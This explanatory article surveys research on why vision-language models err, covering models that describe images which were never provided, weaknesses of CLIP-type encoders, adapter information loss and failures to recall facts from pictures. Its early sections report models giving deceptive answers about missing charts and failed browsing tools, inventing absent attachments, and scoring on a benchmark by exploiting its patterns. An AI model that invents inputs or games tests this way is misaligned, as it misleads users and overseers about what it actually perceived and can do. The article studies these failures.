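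The model had learned how the questions were built, for example which kinds of option tend to be correct. It had not memorised the test, because its developer released it about nine months before the benchmark existed. It had also practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, which is a large advantage over a radiologist taking the test for the first time. The result is almost no evidence of an ability to read X-rays, but it shows how well a model can score by using a benchmark's own patterns. The model also wrote explanations, and the researchers could not tell some of them from the reference explanations.

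Multimodal models seem to use such patterns too, though less when they are told to guess. GPT-5.1 took three of the benchmarks without images, using two different prompts. The usual prompt did not mention that the image was missing. The other told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the prompt that asked for a guess. On MMMU-Pro, that prompt led to worse results in 23 of 30 subjects, better results in five and the same results in two.

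The drop is odd, because the second prompt removes no information. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, whereas a model proceeding as if an image were present describes a picture from which an answer would follow, using patterns it doesn't otherwise use. But the extra instruction also asked for a reason for the answer, so its wording could account for some of the drop, and only one model was tested. Either way, benchmark designers who remove guessable questions by telling a model to guess will probably miss some.

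### Can training stop it?

OpenAI tested its models on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained the newer model on requests with important content missing and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted an answer in 54% of cases, and in 88.8% when the prompt had strict rules about the form of the answer, such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI attributes the rise partly to these rules, which leave no room to say that the image is missing. But GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer in about 34% of cases with or without strict rules, so the newer model did worse even when it was free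 to object.

The table also shows results from a test in which the model had to look something up but its browsing tool did not work. The December figures for missing images are the ones obtained under lenient rules.

| Model and date of test | Image missing (%) | Browsing tool broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3, August 2025 | 87 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December 2025 | 34.1 | 9.4 |
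| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 54 | 9.1 |

The rise from 9% to 34% may not be real, because OpenAI counted answers classified as deceptive in August and any attempt to answer in December. It used the same measure for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the change doesn't explain the rise between those two models.

A low rate on charts also doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. GPT-5 was among the models that described missing images in Phantom-0, months after OpenAI reported the 9% rate. The chart questions may have been more like the training tasks than questions about number plates and newspapers were, and the two groups also graded answers differently.

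Anthropic tests its Claude models more broadly, with 500 prompts that refer to absent attachments or contain unfilled blanks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview (2026) avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of cases. The best earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, did so in 80.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes that model as less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs. Training can therefore reduce the behaviour, but GPT-5.2 shows that a later round of training can bring it back.

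### Is the invented image an inherited error?

When there is no image, the description must come entirely from what the model learned in training and from the wording of the question. The encoder and the adapter have no image to process incorrectly, so mirages look like a clear case of an error inherited from the language model.

Asadi and colleagues nevertheless attribute the effect to joint training on images and text. They suspect that models rewarded for the right answer learn shortcuts that often don't use the image. They say this explanation is an inference, and they did not test a text-only model on Phantom-0.

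This behavior could plausibly come from the language model or from the training that adds images. The web is full of captions and answers about pictures, and a language model trained on the text alone learns to produce such descriptions without ever receiving the pictures. But a text-only assistant can safely answer every question about a photograph by saying that it cannot see photographs. Once it can take images, that reply is usually wrong, and the model has to check whether an image has arrived. If every image question in its training came with an image, nothing in that training taught it to check.

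The chest X-ray guesser shows that a model needs no images in training to write convincing descriptions of them. But the researchers trained it to answer questions about absent images, so this result doesn't show whether an ordinary language model would do the same without that training. A proper test would put the same questions to a backbone and to the multimodal model built on it. It should also ask both models to summarise an attached letter when no letter is attached, because a text-only model might decline to describe a missing picture but still invent the contents of a missing letter.

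The laboratories' tests come closest to this comparison. o3 made things up both when a chart was missing and when its browsing tool failed, and earlier Claude models often wrote out fake results from tools they did not have. So models also invent missing inputs that are not images. We would expect this from a model that had learned that guessing is rewarded, and rewarding honest admissions in GPT-5's training reduced both kinds of invention.

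The two kinds can also change independently. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, answers about missing charts became much more common while answers after a failed search stayed at about 9%. If both came from a single habit inherited from the language model, both should have changed. Anthropic's results also suggest separate causes, since Mythos 5.1 invents inputs less often than earlier models but declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. All these models take images, so none of them is a text-only control. Most likely, the language model supplies the content and a general tendency to answer, and later training largely determines whether the model detects that an image is missing.

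### Does it also happen when there is an image?

A model could receive an image and still answer as if it had none. The answer alone would not reveal this, so *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in the internal features of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

They ran each question with and without its image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the answer with the image "mirage-like". If the run without the image produced a complaint that the image was missing, they labelled it "non-mirage". They also had another model reword each question four times. For some questions the label changed with the wording, which gave them matched pairs with the same image and almost the same question but different labels.

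Linear probes trained on these pairs, using the backbone's layers, identified the label correctly in 57–75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, where chance was 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the answer was always less accurate, by 1 to 13 percentage points. Probes that used the difference between the features with and without the image reached 71–97%, but this is less impressive than it looks because the label also comes from comparing the two runs.

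The labels are rough. A model might identify a fracture from the X-ray and also guess that there was one when not given the X-ray. The first answer would then count as mirage-like because it matched the second, even though the model had used the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. In some, the model answers from the text alone. In others, it forms something like a false image in its internal features and answers from that. To measure how much the text gives away, they compared the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ after the real question $Q$ with its probability after an empty one, $Q_\emptyset$ ("What is the answer?"):

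$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^*\mid Q) - \log p(a^*\mid Q_\emptyset)$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question made the correct answer roughly three times as likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less likely. Yet VQA-RAD also produced many mirage-like answers, and the probes usually detected them best there. Based on this, the researchers hypothesize that false images affect the answers when the text gives little help, but nobody has yet observed such an image in the features or shown that removing it changes the answer.

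They found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or the adapter, but they could not have found any with the matched pairs. Both questions in a pair share one image, and the encoder processes it without the question, so its output is the same whether or not the answer is mirage-like.

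## What errors does the vision encoder introduce?

A vision encoder compresses an image that may have several million pixels into a few hundred or a few thousand lists of numbers. Detail lost at this stage causes errors specific to image input. How much detail survives depends largely on the encoder's training and how many pixels it receives.

### What CLIP learns from captions

LLaVA and many other models use the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report that they first trained a model to write the text for each image. They then switched to the easier task of picking the right text from a list, with which the encoder learned to recognise objects about 12 times as efficiently.

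For each batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts, CLIP turns every image and every text into a single list of numbers. The similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and text $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if both point in the same direction. Training minimises the contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

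The first term measures how well the model picks the right text for each image, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for each text. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter.

Suppose a photograph of three kayaks is paired with the caption "Kayaks at the Perito Moreno Glacier" in a batch of 32,768 pairs, the size Radford and colleagues used. The other captions describe unrelated things such as birthday cakes and football matches. If the photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.10 to each of the others, and $\tau$ is 0.01, the model picks the right caption with a probability of 0.9999. The loss is almost zero, and the encoder only had to detect kayaks and ice.

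A second photograph shows the same scene with four kayaks. The same caption fits it, so encoding the number of kayaks would not reduce the loss. If both photographs were in one batch with this caption, the loss would be lowest when both images were equally similar to the caption.

The number of kayaks would matter if one caption began "Three kayaks", another began "Four kayaks", and both were in the same batch. If the encoder didn't represent the number, both captions would match the photograph equally well, and the probability of the right one would drop to 0.5. But any two photographs share a batch only about once in 12,000 passes through the data, and Radford and colleagues made 32 passes.

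The same reasoning applies to positions and fine detail, which short captions often leave out. Negation is harder still, because people seldom write captions about what is absent. Even in a caption that does, such as "A glacier without boats", the word "glacier" is usually enough to identify the right image.

According to *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), the choice of matching pairs in contrastive training controls which images a model treats as equivalent. Image-only training might match a picture with a rotated copy of itself, while CLIP matches it with its caption. This gives CLIP's encoder little reason to record details that captions omit, but doesn't force it to discard them, because two images can have different features and still be equally similar to a caption.

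### Pairs of images that CLIP barely distinguishes

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for details that CLIP had missed. They compared it with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, and searched for pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these "CLIP-blind pairs" and used 150 of them to build MMVP, a test with simple questions about the visible difference between the two images, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

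A model gets credit for a pair of images only if it answers correctly for both, so random guessing would score 25%. In late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above that, while LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and most of the other models scored below it. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, which put them more than 50 points ahead of GPT-4V.

We would expect a model that can't tell the two images apart to score below 25%. It gives the same answer both times, and since the right answers differ, it fails the pair. This makes low scores hard to compare, because a model could rise from 5% to 25% just by answering each question at random.

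Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine kinds, including direction, number, position and viewpoint. CLIP and the models built on it tended to fail on the same kinds, with a correlation above 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. With only nine points, however, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Some kinds of question may also be difficult for any encoder. *Unveiling Glitches* (2024) lists similar faults in CLIP, including confusion about direction, colour, size and number.

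Changing the encoder is a more direct test. Tong and colleagues trained LLaVA with features from both CLIP and DINOv2, which raised its MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7% without harming its ability to follow instructions. The same change raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 24.7% to 28.0%, a difference of five pairs. LLaVA's gain is larger, but both of its scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from correctly perceiving the difference between paired images.

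### Does high similarity mean the detail is lost?

Two image features with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, and a later network may be able to use the difference. CLIP's similarity score also compares one vector per image, while LLaVA receives one for every patch. A kayak that hardly affects the whole-image vector could be obvious in the vectors for the patches that contain it.

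*On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) makes the related objection that matching images to texts by similarity mostly measures information that is linearly available in the features, while a language model can also extract information encoded in more complicated ways. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) provides some evidence for this. In some tests with categories that a CLIP-type encoder had difficulty telling apart, LLaVA models using the same encoder were over 20% more accurate than similarity matching.

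Similarity can also be high when an encoder has clearly recorded the difference. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) compared the features of 35 images with and without added text. In the deeper layers of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, the two versions had a similarity above 0.95, which by Tong and colleagues' threshold would suggest that the encoder barely detects the text. Yet in *VISTA-Bench* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only 2.7 points of accuracy when it received questions as images of text instead of ordinary text, compared with 25.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

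### Details smaller than a patch

An encoder can't preserve detail that disappears when the image is shrunk to fit it. *Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (2026) reports that images in V*, a test of finding small things in large photographs, average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, and that the relevant detail covers less than 0.05% of the area. At full size, that is at most about 42 by 42 pixels. In an image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, it is at most about 5 by 5, roughly an eighth of the area of one LLaVA patch. If the detail is a sign reading "Boats 10:30", no later component can recover the time from the shrunken image.

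Higher resolution preserves more of the sign but produces more visual tokens. GPT-4o, released in 2024, used 85 tokens for an image in low-resolution mode. At higher resolution, it added 170 tokens for each tile of 512 by 512 pixels, so an image with four tiles used 765 tokens.

Higher resolution helps only when the missing detail is small. In Tong and colleagues' tests, raising LLaVA's resolution from 224 to 336 pixels on a side more than doubled the number of visual tokens but raised its score on the MMVP benchmark only from 5.5% to 6.0%. A feature such as a dog's head is large enough to see at either resolution, so the problem was more likely in how the model represented or used it.

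Higher resolution can make a large pattern harder to find. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 112 artificial scenes, each containing a large hidden word or object. At normal size, the models identified no more than 5.4% of either kind. When the researchers shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model identified at least 91%. They suggest that at high resolution, textures such as leaves and bricks dominate the features and mask the overall shape.

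### Look-alikes and likely companions

When weak visual information causes an error, the model often mistakes a thing for something that looks like it. It might read "10:30" on the sign as "18:30", or describe a floating log as a kayak. An error caused by expectation, like the invented tour boat, doesn't have to resemble anything in the picture.

The vision encoder's errors can be hard to separate from the language model's. *Leveraging Cross-Modal Neighbor Representation for Improved CLIP Classification* (2024) describes an emu that CLIP identified as a camel, partly because of its colour and partly because the background looked like a desert. CLIP has no language model writing its answers, so an association between camels and deserts can come from the encoder's own training.

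*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) found both kinds of error using BlindTest, a set of seven simple tasks. The tasks include deciding whether two circles overlap, counting the points where two lines cross, naming a circled letter in a word, and following coloured paths on a map. Four leading models from 2024 averaged 58.1%, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.8%. Chance was 24%, and the researchers expected people to score 100%.

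When models misidentified the circled letter in a word, they often named a neighbouring one. Spacing the letters out raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy to 95%. Of its 40 remaining errors, 12 were neighbouring letters, 15 were "g" instead of "q", and 13 came from treating the circle as part of the letter, such as reading a circled "a" as "@".

When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five overlapping circles, it answered "5" in 99.7% of cases, probably because the pictures resembled the Olympic logo. Moving the circles apart made them easier to distinguish and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 66% to 100%. It did not reliably help Gemini, because extra space does little to correct a strong bias toward answering "5".

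### Were the models really blind?

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoder features of two small models, one with a CLIP encoder and one with SigLIP, a similar encoder trained on images and captions. They concluded that the features contained enough information for at least two of the tasks.

| Task | Chance (%) | Probe on encoder features (%) | Complete model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
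| Do the two circles overlap or touch? | 50 | 99.8–100 | 73–84 |
| How many times do the lines cross? | 33 | 99.5–100 | 33–38 |

The probes remained almost perfect on features taken after the adapter, so the information had reached the backbone and the models failed to use it. On the line task, the models did little better than chance.

Another comparison supports this. The versions of LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters have identical vision encoders, but the larger one was much better at naming circled letters and better at counting shapes that had been moved apart.

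The results refute the claim that CLIP-type encoders can't represent fine geometry, but clean drawings don't show whether an encoder preserves the details of ordinary pictures, such as a small kayak in a cluttered photograph. As in the test with five-legged mammals, the probes also had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples, here 8,880 drawings of circles and 4,410 of lines. The researchers did not probe the harder tasks, such as counting overlapping shapes or following paths.

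### Newer encoders and image tools

Models improved considerably on BlindTest by 2025. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores from the spring of that year:

| Model | BlindTest (%) | MMVP (%) | V* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL, with reasoning | 92.1 | 69.3 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.3 | 70.7 | 79.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.0 | no valid result | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 69 | 66.7 | 86.4 |
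| o1 | 57.0 | no valid result | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4 | 70.7 | 73.9 |

GPT-4o matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMVP but was 34 points behind on BlindTest, so the two tests measure different weaknesses. Seed1.5-VL scored 90.8% on BlindTest without reasoning, so reasoning contributed little to its success.

Seed1.5-VL has a new encoder with 532 million parameters that classifies images, on average, about as accurately as one with 6 billion. The developers also trained the complete model to spot small differences between pairs of pictures, including changes in line width and object size. The model's high BlindTest score could therefore reflect practice at using visual features as well as better features from the encoder.

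Many models still struggled to compare two similar images in early 2025. *VLM²-Bench* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell what had changed and what had stayed the same between a picture and an edited copy. GPT-4o scored 37% on the matching task, compared with 95% for people.

The encoder normally doesn't receive the question, so it can't give more detail to the part of the picture the question is about. More recent models that can run code can use the question to find the relevant area, crop it and encode it again at a larger size. In the V* example, cropping a square of 448 by 448 pixels before shrinking it to 224 by 224 would give the detail about 18 times as many pixels.

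Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 announcement of *Qwen3.5* compares scores with and without a code interpreter. BabyVision (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of basic visual skills.

| Model | V* (%) | BabyVision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, with code interpreter | 95.8 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.5, without it | 91.1 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.9 | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.0 | 14.2 |

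The code interpreter removed more than half of Qwen3.5's errors on V*, where the task is mostly to find and enlarge a detail. On BabyVision, Qwen3.5 still got nearly half the questions wrong with the interpreter. Scores from different companies are not always comparable. For instance, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better on V* in ByteDance's tests than Claude Opus 4.5 did in Alibaba's.

The remaining weaknesses vary by task and model. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that no model exceeded 20.5% at counting three-dimensional blocks in BabyVision, a task people always got right. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% at tracing lines through intersections, while most of the other models scored zero. When University of Auckland researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini clinical vision tests, the systems recognised objects very well but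 compared line lengths and unfamiliar shapes poorly, according to Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (2026).

*SenseBench* (May 2026) tested newer models on low-level perception of satellite and aerial images. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 62.5%, compared with 89.8% for people. As with the miscounted kayaks, the wrong answers alone don't show which part of the model caused them. Cropping can restore pixels lost when an image is shrunk, but it doesn't help a model compare two lines that are already large and clear.

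## What is lost between the vision encoder and the language model?

A multimodal model may say that a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier was taken in Chile, even if its vision encoder captures enough detail to identify the glacier and its language model contains the fact that the glacier is in Argentina. The adapter between the two may have dropped some of the visual information, or it may have passed everything on in a form that the language model cannot use early enough.

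### Keeping every patch or compressing the image

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares two types of adapter. A feature-preserving adapter gives the backbone one visual token for every patch. Later versions of LLaVA do this with a two-layer network, which replaced the original matrix. A feature-compressing adapter produces fewer tokens than there are patches. Qwen2.5-VL merges every four neighbouring patches into one, and Idefics2 uses 64 trained queries that each collect information from the whole image.

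| Model | Encoder output (patches × numbers) | Adapter output (tokens × numbers) | Total numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 590,000 → 2,359,000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 737,000 → 516,000 |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 664,000 → 262,000 |

LLaVA's adapter has room for everything the encoder produced, though it may not keep it all. Idefics2 has to fit the image into 40% as many numbers. This may lose little from a photograph of ice and sky, where neighbouring patches are nearly identical, but more from a page of small print.

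To measure what changes, the researchers found the $k$ most similar images to each image $x$, once with the features from before the adapter and once with those from after it. They then calculated the overlap between the two sets:

$$R(x,k)=\frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

The overlap reached 62% for LLaVA but only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL. A low overlap shows that the adapter rearranged the features, but not that it lost information. Qwen2.5-VL's adapter improved the results when the features were used to search for photographs of the same bird species. A correct match appeared among the first five results in 11.7% of searches with features taken before the adapter and 26.4% with features taken after it. LLaVA's rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2%, despite its higher overlap.

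They also trained networks to reconstruct the encoder's features from the adapter's output. The average error on COCO photographs was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL. The features had been scaled to a variance of one, so if the error is averaged over all the numbers, 1.07 is no better than always guessing the mean. The Qwen2.5-VL network probably failed to learn the task, since the bird searches show that the adapter's output held plenty of information. LLaVA's results are more useful, and show that it answered questions less accurately when the relevant patches were harder to reconstruct.

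### Naming a thing and showing it

Venhoff and colleagues tested how well vision-language models can use what they recognise. They took pictures from Wikipedia, and GPT-4.1 wrote questions about the subjects without naming them. Each vision-language model received the picture and the question, while the text-only model paired with it received the question and the subject's name. Each pair answered 1,000 questions about subjects the vision-language model had correctly identified.

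Eleven of the 14 vision-language models recalled fewer facts from the image than the text model did from the name. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for ten of them, first when they answered directly and then when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Name, direct | Image, direct | Difference | Name, step by step | Image, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 59 | 77 | +18 | 54 | 72 |
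| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70 | 81 | +11 | 65 | 82 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56 | 72 | +16 | 55 | 63 |
| Pixtral-12B | 59 | 64 | +5 | 55 | 52 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 32 | 44 | +12 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 64 | 69 | +5 | 58 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70 | 72 | +2 | 65 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51 | 47 | −4 | 48 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 59 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 27 | +4 | 21 | 21 |

In every row, the error rate from the name alone is much higher than the difference that the image makes. LLaVA-1.5-13B was wrong on 72% of questions with the image, and its text model was already wrong on 56%. It is tempting to call the 56% inherited and the other 16% added, but the difference is a net figure. Let $b$ be the share of questions that both models got wrong, $i$ the share wrong only with the image, and $t$ the share wrong only with the name. Then

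$$(b+i)-(b+t)=i-t$$

The study does not report $b$, the share of questions both models got wrong, but the totals limit it. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, $b$ must be between 28% and 56% of all questions, so the text model also failed on between 39% and 78% of the questions LLaVA got wrong. For GPT-4o the range is 0% to 85%, which is too wide to be of much use. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better with the image than its backbone did with the name, but images could still have caused some errors while preventing more. Even knowing $b$ would not give an exact measure of inheritance, because the two models may give different wrong answers to the same question.

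The rows are also hard to compare because each model answered a different set of questions, about the subjects it recognised. LLaVA-MORE and Llama-3.2-Vision were compared with the same text model, Llama 3.1 8B, which got 59% wrong on one set and 64% on the other. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 have no separate backbone in this test, so their first column shows the same model answering from text. LLaVA-1.5 was compared with Llama 2 Chat, although it is built on Vicuna, another descendant of Llama 2.

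The prompt required an answer of one to five words and did not mention the option of declining to answer, so some of these errors might have been admissions of ignorance in an ordinary conversation.

### Looking up facts in early layers

Earlier research on text models found that feed-forward networks in the early layers retrieve facts about a subject at the words that name it. When the text mentions the Perito Moreno Glacier, for example, they might add that it is in Argentina. Later layers then move this information to the position where the model produces its answer.

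Venhoff and colleagues propose that weaker vision-language models recognise the subject of an image too late to retrieve facts about it. By the time the middle layers identify the Perito Moreno Glacier in a picture, the layers that would have retrieved its country have already run.

To find out which layers each model relied on, they added random noise to the input features of the name or the image, then estimated how much each component mattered:

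$$a=\left|\sum_d \frac{\partial L}{\partial H_d}\left(H_d^{\text{clean}}-H_d^{\text{noisy}}\right)\right|$$

Here $H_d$ is one of the numbers a component outputs, and $L$ measures how much the noise changed the model's prediction. A high $a$ means that restoring the component's normal output should bring the prediction much closer to the original.

In the text models, the early layers at the subject's name mattered, as did the middle and late layers at the last position before the answer. In the three LLaVA models tested, only the middle and late layers at that last position mattered. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had lost little or no accuracy, both mattered.

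Linear probes gave similar results. In the LLaVA models, they could not reliably identify the object until the middle-to-late layers, whereas in Gemma and Qwen they could from the start. However, the researchers trained these probes on features at the question's words, not at the image's positions, so the results show when the object's identity reached the question. The visual tokens may have contained it earlier.

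In the most direct test, the researchers selected, for each LLaVA model, 100 questions that it got wrong and the text model got right. They then copied the text model's early feed-forward outputs for the subject's name into LLaVA while it processed the image. On average, this corrected 35% of the errors, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions.

This is good evidence that the early layers matter, but the comparison favours the chosen positions. An image has no words marking where the name should go, so the researchers picked the position where the insertion would do most to promote the text model's answer, which was always correct for these questions. They also reported the range of layers that worked best. Even with these advantages, about two thirds of the errors remained.

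The results of another intervention, back-patching, fit the theory less well. This method runs the model twice, and on the second run it feeds visual features from later layers into an earlier one. If late recognition were the whole problem, this should help a lot, because the early layers would receive a subject the model had already recognised. But it corrected only 13% of the errors. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) also found limited benefit for factual recall, although back-patching closed 32% of the overall gap between matching image and text tasks.

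Step-by-step reasoning was often more effective. The prompt asked the model to describe the image, identify the subject and summarise what it knew before answering. Once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name is ordinary text, and the early layers can process it as usual. Pixtral-12B gained 12 points, while its text model gained four. GPT-4o's gap disappeared. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse, partly because its answers became less structured.

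### The right content in the wrong form

Venhoff and colleagues argue that early layers fail to use visual features that contain the right information because these features do not resemble the word vectors that the first layer normally receives. In three LLaVA models, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.06 to 0.08, which means they were almost at right angles. But a word's vector is also nearly at right angles to those of most other words, so a visual token that perfectly matched the word "ice" could still have a low average similarity to the whole vocabulary.

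For a more informative comparison, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026, *LatentLens*) ran about three million image captions through a language model, stored the features of the words at several layers, and looked for the stored features most similar to each visual token. For one patch of a church tower, a close match was the word "clocks" in a caption about a tower.

GPT-5 judged that 68% of visual tokens across 15 vision-language models had at least one match that fitted the image. Comparing the tokens with plain word vectors gave only 32%. Many visual tokens therefore have a recognisable meaning as soon as they enter the backbone, but they resemble words it has already processed for several layers, typically 8 to 16, more than words that have just entered it.

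The language model's early layers learned to retrieve facts from the features of newly read words, but visual tokens already resemble representations from its middle layers. This mismatch could explain why the early layers fail to retrieve facts about an image even when its features arrive intact. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the mismatch affects answers.

The layer at which visual features come to resemble language features may also depend on the language model. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Venhoff's group trained only a linear adapter between a frozen vision encoder and a frozen language model. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's features into simpler parts, they found that the resemblance emerged gradually in the middle-to-later layers. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*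 (2026) reports that this delay does not occur in every language model.

### Two earlier studies of the same gap

In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked a vision-language model questions about celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, giving it either the subject's name or a picture. They kept only subjects that the model could identify. Knowledge lost during multimodal training would lower the scores for both names and pictures, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

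Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested seven models, including GPT-4V, and filtered the questions more strictly. They kept a question only if the model identified the subject and answered correctly when it had both the name and the picture. They also removed questions the model could answer without knowing the subject.

| Study | Model | Correct from name (%) | Correct from image (%) | Share of accuracy lost (%) |
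|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3 | 27.6 | 39 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 37 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Qwen2-VL | 47.6 | 43.3 | 9 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 7 |
| Ashok and colleagues | Average of seven models | 84.7 | 42.1 | 50 |

The 43-point drop in the last row is so much larger than the others mostly because Ashok and colleagues had removed the facts that the models didn't know. As a share of accuracy, the loss is closer to what the other two studies found for LLaVA.

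The gap was largest on an arithmetic task that involved no facts about the world. The models had to add a number to a digit or multiply the two. They were right 98.7% of the time when the digit was given as text but only 31.3% when it was handwritten in an image, even though they had identified it correctly. Failing to look up stored facts may therefore be only one case of a broader difficulty in using what the model has recognised.

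Unlike Venhoff and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because recognition uses so many layers that too few remain for finding the answer. They replaced LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual features with those of another picture at different layers. When they did this at any layer up to about 20 of 32, the model usually named the subject of the new picture, so the decisive information was still moving out of the visual tokens at that point. When asked for the name of somebody's spouse or parent, models often gave the name of the person in the picture, as if they had completed only the first step.

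Their data complicate both explanations. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE, they separated subjects that the model could identify from its early visual features from those that needed more processing. The gap was slightly larger for the first group, at 18.2 points against 15.4 in one version and 18.3 against 17.0 in the other, although it should have been smaller if late recognition caused it. Early recognition at the image's positions may not help if the information still reaches the question late.

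Ashok and colleagues were able to detect the failures from LLaVA's internal features, though its answers gave no sign of them. A linear probe on one of the model's later layers did this with 92.6% to 99.3% accuracy on the four sets of questions. On OK-VQA, a more varied set of image questions, a probe reached only 64.3%, compared with 51.3% for always choosing the more common outcome.

### Things without a name

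If a model uses a picture most easily after turning it into words, it should have trouble with anything that has no name. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with matching tasks. A model saw one marked item and had to find its match among four options in a second image. Some items were easy to name, such as a bicycle pedal, a star or a celebrity the model recognised, and others were hard to name, such as the joint between two bicycle tubes, a random squiggle or a computer-generated face.

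The researchers also compared the model's internal features directly and chose the option most similar to the marked item. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, with named items first and unnamed items second. Chance is 25%.

| Items to match | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) | Comparing features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on objects | 53.8 / 40.3 | 65.3 / 47.9 | 68.6 / 61.6 |
| Faces | 83.9 / 65.7 | 85.2 / 63.8 | 92.8 / 74.1 |
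| Shapes | 99.7 / 57.1 | 99.9 / 37.7 | 100 / 86.1 |

For squiggles, using features from inside the backbone gave the right answer 86.1% of the time, while the model answered correctly only 57.1% of the time, so most of the necessary detail had passed through the adapter. The feature scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each task. They are also lower for unnamed items than for named ones, so part of the difference comes from the features themselves.

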